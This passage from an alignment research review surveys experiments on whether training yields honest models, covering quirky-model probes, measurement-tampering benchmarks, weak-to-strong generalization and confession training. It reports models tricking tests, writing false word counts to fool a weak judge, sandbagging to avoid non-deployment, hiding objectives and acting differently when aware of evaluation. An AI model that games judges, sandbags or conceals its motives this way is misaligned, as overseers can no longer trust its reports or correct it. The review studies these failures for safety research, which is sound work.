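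But the same text trains a model to predict what particular people would write, including their mistakes. It contains exam answers written for a marker, reviews written for an editor and many replies meant to please someone. A model therefore also learns to produce answers that a careful reader would approve, and specifying that behaviour may take just as few bits. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that as language models become harder to understand, it will be less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

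The belief that early honesty lasts also has a counterexample. As a model improves, it may develop a new way of representing the world alongside the old one. The honest policy then needs a second dictionary to translate the new representation, even while that representation contributes only a little. If simulating a person is simpler than adding the dictionary, the model might keep answering honestly about what the old representation covers and imitate human answers about the rest.

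In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether learning to predict text favours correct answers. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

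| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models preferred the truth to random errors. The smaller ones scored low partly because they spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training. No model preferred the truth to a false rule applied consistently. Scores slightly below 50% in that comparison are mostly due to the shorter wording of the false solutions.

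Simplicity would explain this contrast, since a model has to memorise random errors one by one but can learn a false rule once. Krestnikov tested this explanation by making a false rule for multiplication more complicated, which should have raised the correct share if simplicity decided the outcome. For models with 86 million parameters, the correct share was 55.6% when the rule stored one number and 51.3% when it stored 64. He concludes that compression motivated the experiments but is not a mechanism they measured. The result for the one-number rule also shows that models sometimes prefer the truth to a consistent error, which he can't yet explain.

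In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov changed only how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. When they followed from the problem by a rule the models could learn, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule produced. Models can learn a judge's systematic mistakes in the same way, so pretraining may filter out people's random slips and keep their shared errors. However, these models saw right and wrong solutions equally often, which is a harsher test than training on mostly true text.

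Pretraining also helps honesty less as models learn things that people don't know. A model can learn from pretraining text how to say that a diamond is missing, because people have often written about missing things. But the text has no examples of people explaining concepts that no person has. A model that relies on such concepts would still need to learn how to translate them into human language, while saying what people would approve of would work as before.

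## Which tied solution do trained models learn in experiments?

To find out which of two tied solutions a model learns, researchers can train it on a task where both earn the same score, then test it on cases where the two give different answers. In these experiments, models often learn the honest solution, but not reliably. They are most likely to learn it when they already represent the truth clearly and the other solution is hard to learn, and some of the most encouraging experiments were designed with both of these conditions.

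### Same score, different behaviour

In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin always lay at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

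Chance can also decide what a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in image recognition and medical imaging, where networks with different seeds performed similarly on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data.

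A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that training favours one solution.

### Does a probe find the truth or the model's next answer?

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test that is closer to honesty. They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 yes/no tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a false rule when the name Bob appeared. For example, Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so 34 + 25 becomes 69.

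The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice's name. The model answers those prompts correctly, so a probe that detects the truth fits as well as one that predicts the model's output. Only prompts with Bob's name distinguish the two.

The probes mostly tracked the truth rather than Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues measured how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones, scaling the results so that a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0% and one trained on correct answers scored 100%. The best method reached 89% on Bob's prompts. It still reached 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

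Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer, even though they had done well on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one. Developers can apply this rule without labels for Bob.

CCS, which searches for consistent answers without using labels, rarely followed the model's output, but it scored only 54% on the hard test, and 15% when its training data also included Bob's prompts. With one 7-billion-parameter model, its score also fell from 67% to about zero when the wording of the questions varied.

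The design encourages models to work out the correct answer. Training rewarded them for correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, and one word marked when to depart from this. A model can do this by computing the correct answer in its middle layers and altering it afterwards. A model that has learned to imitate a judge on every question has less need to compute the correct answer first.

Cooney, Africa and Irving raise a different problem in *Did you lie?*: a model trained to say false things may not believe they are false. It may have come to believe them, or it may produce the words by reflex. The paper surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive or hide something, and for most of them it found only limited evidence that the models held the belief they were supposed to be lying about. This makes earlier lie-detector results hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeded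 or failed. The evidence is stronger for Mallen and colleagues' models than for most, since a probe trained on correct labels could read the truth from Bob's prompts almost as well as from Alice's.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth, without deciding what the truth was. Their detector learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's about 95% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many more such detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

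### Did it happen, or do the sensors only show it?

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the diamond in the vault into an experiment. They generated short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a list that starts out containing a diamond. Three measurements then check whether the list's contents are shiny enough, are hard enough, and print the word "Diamond". In some programs the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks still pass because other actions leave a hard rock in its place and replace the code behind the remaining checks.

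The training data includes a trusted set of simple programs where the measurements always match the truth, so "the diamond is there" and "all three checks pass" are either both true or both false. The test uses pairs of programs that pass all the checks, one with the diamond and one without, and measures how often the classifier rates the one with the diamond higher. A classifier that has learned only to predict the checks should score about 50%.

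In the first of three other tasks, the classifier judges whether a Python function is correct, and the measurements are the results of its tests. A function that is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The second task uses stories in which an AI system has to meet a profit target and may deceive the auditors. In the third, a text comes with a list of conditions, each of which triggers certain edits if the text meets it. The classifier judges whether the text meets the final condition, and the measurements check the edited text for signs of the matching edits. The base models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

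Simple training on the trusted examples didn't reliably produce a truth detector. On the stories, some probes trained this way scored well below 50%, meaning they usually rated faked profits above real ones. They had learned a third pattern that also fit the trusted stories, rather than either of the two intended rules.

The most successful technique used extra information. It trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, because something must have interfered with at least one of them. This beat simple training on three of the four tasks but didn't help on the fourth, the function task. There, no technique came close to a probe trained on correct labels, and the simple methods did better than the elaborate ones. The technique also needs some tampering attempts to fail visibly, because if every attempt succeeded, the measurements would always agree and the probe would have no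 disagreements to train on.

The result is less built into this benchmark than into the quirky models, because nobody trained the benchmark's models to report the truth on the difficult examples. The benchmark is still artificial, since the researchers wrote the tampering by hand and selected techniques partly using true labels that a developer wouldn't have.

### From easy questions to hard ones

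Developers can check answers to easy questions, so it matters whether models that learn to answer those well also answer hard ones well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well many models had answered them. It then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefit of training shrank significantly as the gap between levels widened, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. This held across model families and sizes.

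*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler examples from a set of tasks. Every training method improved performance on more complex examples except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies worked answers. GRPO did best. When the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, most of the benefit disappeared, and some models got worse.

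These studies measure accuracy, so they can't distinguish a model that stops telling the truth from one that can't find it. They do show that the gap between "easy" and "hard" varies widely in size. The gap between a three-step plan and a five-step plan is much smaller than the gap between visible theft and theft that no person could detect.

### Can a strong model outgrow a weak teacher?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for human judges. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

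This is a harder test than a tie, because training on the teacher's mistakes strictly favours a student that copies them. If the student is still more accurate than its teacher, something other than the labels must account for the extra accuracy.

Burns and colleagues measured this pull as the share of the gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% after learning from correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, the student typically recovered about half. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task of the reward model in RLHF.

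Burns and colleagues name two ways their set-up makes the method look better than it should. Their strong models had probably never learned to represent the errors of a small language model, while a future model will represent human errors very well and so imitate them more easily. The pretraining data also included human-level answers to such questions, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit.

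Theoretical work supports the first worry. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits only the teacher errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one for a given student. A language model can represent many human errors, so it may filter out few of them.

The student may also succeed because it has more capacity than the teacher, because its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or because training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists these explanations and studies a case where none of them applies. In its simple regression model, the number of examples that the teacher labels also matters. If early stopping or a shortage of labels keeps the student from learning the teacher's errors, longer training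 on more labels could lead the student to learn them.

In the most recent test of the same approach, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to teach a 4-billion-parameter model which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

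It is less clear how far the agents' methods carry over. The best one also worked on checking mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. One of the top methods improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how they elicited judgements from the base model, and they didn't try richer ways of asking. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and sometimes used this to try many random seeds and choose the best. A developer without correct labels to select by would therefore probably get less than the 97%.

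### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to change the reward so that honesty competes less with other goals. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes two outputs. The main answer earns reward for everything developers want, such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A system message then prompts the model to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

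A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. The judge doesn't need to know what the model really did, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

#### Why admitting might be easier than lying

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is the "path of least resistance" in a confession, even for a model that could fool both the judge of its answers and the judge of its confessions. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, tricking the tests earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can show exactly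 how it tricked the tests, and a judge can check that admission much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward than a false denial.

The reward gap for a confession is therefore the chance that the judge accepts a true admission minus the chance that it accepts a false denial. The 50% in the table comes from Barak and colleagues' example, and the other figures are invented.

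| What the model did | Judge accepts an admission | Judge accepts a denial | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricked the tests in a way it can demonstrate | 95% | 50% | +0.45 |
| Did something the judge can't check either way | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Did something subtle that is hard to explain | 90% | 98% | −0.08 |

Confessions turn a tie into a strict preference for honesty only in cases like the first row. The undetectable diamond swap belongs in one of the other two rows. A model that swapped the diamond could confess to some trivial fault and earn full marks, because the judge would not notice that the confession left out the swap.

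Defenders can reply that a model rarely knows exactly what the judge will notice, so a full admission is the safer choice. This argument is persuasive for cheating that leaves evidence, but weaker for a model that can predict its judge well, which is the case the ELK problem is about.

#### What the experiments found

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from those used in training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, cheating and scheming. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking its instructions and then failing to admit it. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it admits it. The model would have failed to admit about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

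One experiment used a weak judge for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting its failures. But the confessions became more accurate during the same training. By the end, the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures, although the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool.

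This is good evidence for the path-of-least-resistance argument in the kind of case where it should work best. The misbehaviour was simple, and even a weak judge could confirm it once the model had pointed it out.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but it made a model that had misbehaved much more likely to state that it had failed an objective because of the bad behaviour. The biggest change was that the model less often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. The model may have become more thorough as much as more honest, since a model that says it is unsure isn't necessarily hiding anything.

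Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran a clearer test, because their original model lied. They taught models to admit simple factual mistakes, then asked them about hidden objectives they had been pursuing in other tasks. The score combined how many hidden objectives the questioning exposed with how few false alarms it raised. The original model scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98 out of 1. Admitting a wrong answer is quite different from admitting a secret goal, so this is one of the better signs that honesty can spread beyond the training questions. However, questioning the trained model recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, so a model can admit having an objective and still leave out much of what it was.

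#### Where confessions fail

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed admissions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession that is wrong for these reasons is still honest, so rewarding honesty can't correct it.

The failures on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, look less innocent. In this test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that confessions seemed to get worse on this test after training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They call these cases borderline, but a judge can't verify the missing motive from the answers alone, and the argument for confessions gives the least reason to expect honesty about motives.

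Confessions also cover only what developers think to ask about, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, either in place of the chain of thought or alongside it. The results were mixed, and in many cases the monitor did worse with confessions. Some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a list of broken instructions isn't designed to capture. However, confessions worked even when the model had written no chain of thought.

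The largest gap in the evidence is whether the model has learned to report everything it knows it did wrong, or whatever a judge would recognise as wrong. These two policies earn the same reward whenever the judge can recognise the misbehaviour. In the tests after training, another model with a definition of the bad behaviour decided whether the confession mentioned it, so both policies could do well there too. Telling them apart would require misbehaviour that the model understands but its usual judge would consistently overlook.

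### Seeds, scale and distance from training

Few experiments on honesty have been repeated often enough to show how much chance matters. Where researchers did repeat runs, chance often mattered a great deal. Different seeds led CCS to different patterns in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments, random rewards improved some runs and harmed others, and Bottman and Oblomkov found that near-identical runs diverged near the point where bluffing and honest effort earned the same. The 96 quirky models cover a broad range of tasks and base models, but they aren't repeated runs of one experiment.

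Probes recovered more of the truth from the more capable quirky models, perhaps because those models represented it more clearly. But a clearer representation doesn't make a model more likely to report the truth. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more knowledgeable but not more honest under pressure.

The biggest problems appear on data unlike the training data. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating honest statements as more deceptive than lies. On those datasets, trusting such a probe would be worse than guessing. The probes had worked fairly well within single scenarios, which is all that a developer could check in advance.

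Dishonesty doesn't necessarily spread far either. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning usually behaved almost the same afterwards as models trained on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted a model's knowledge had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty. These results make accidental training on falsehoods less worrying, but they also weaken the hope that a model has one general disposition to be honest, which training on checkable questions could strengthen everywhere.

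How strongly training holds a model to its starting point can matter as much as the reward. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with an imperfect lie detector produced honest or dishonest models depending on the strength of this constraint and the detector's accuracy.

There is little evidence from frontier models. OpenAI describes its confession training as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, and the one reported attempt to apply a leading weak-to-strong method to a production model produced no measurable gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, in its own alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It adds that readers should consider the model's awareness of being evaluated, since a model that recognises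 a test may behave differently outside it.

The missing experiment would use a frontier model and a judge whose mistakes the model can predict. Developers would train the model only on questions that the judge gets right, then test it on questions where the judge is wrong and the developers have reliable answers from another source, such as a proof checker. They would also need evidence that the model knows the right answers, because otherwise they could not tell whether it was imitating the judge or simply didn't know. They would have to repeat the training with several seeds, which is expensive at that scale, because a single honest model could be the result of chance.
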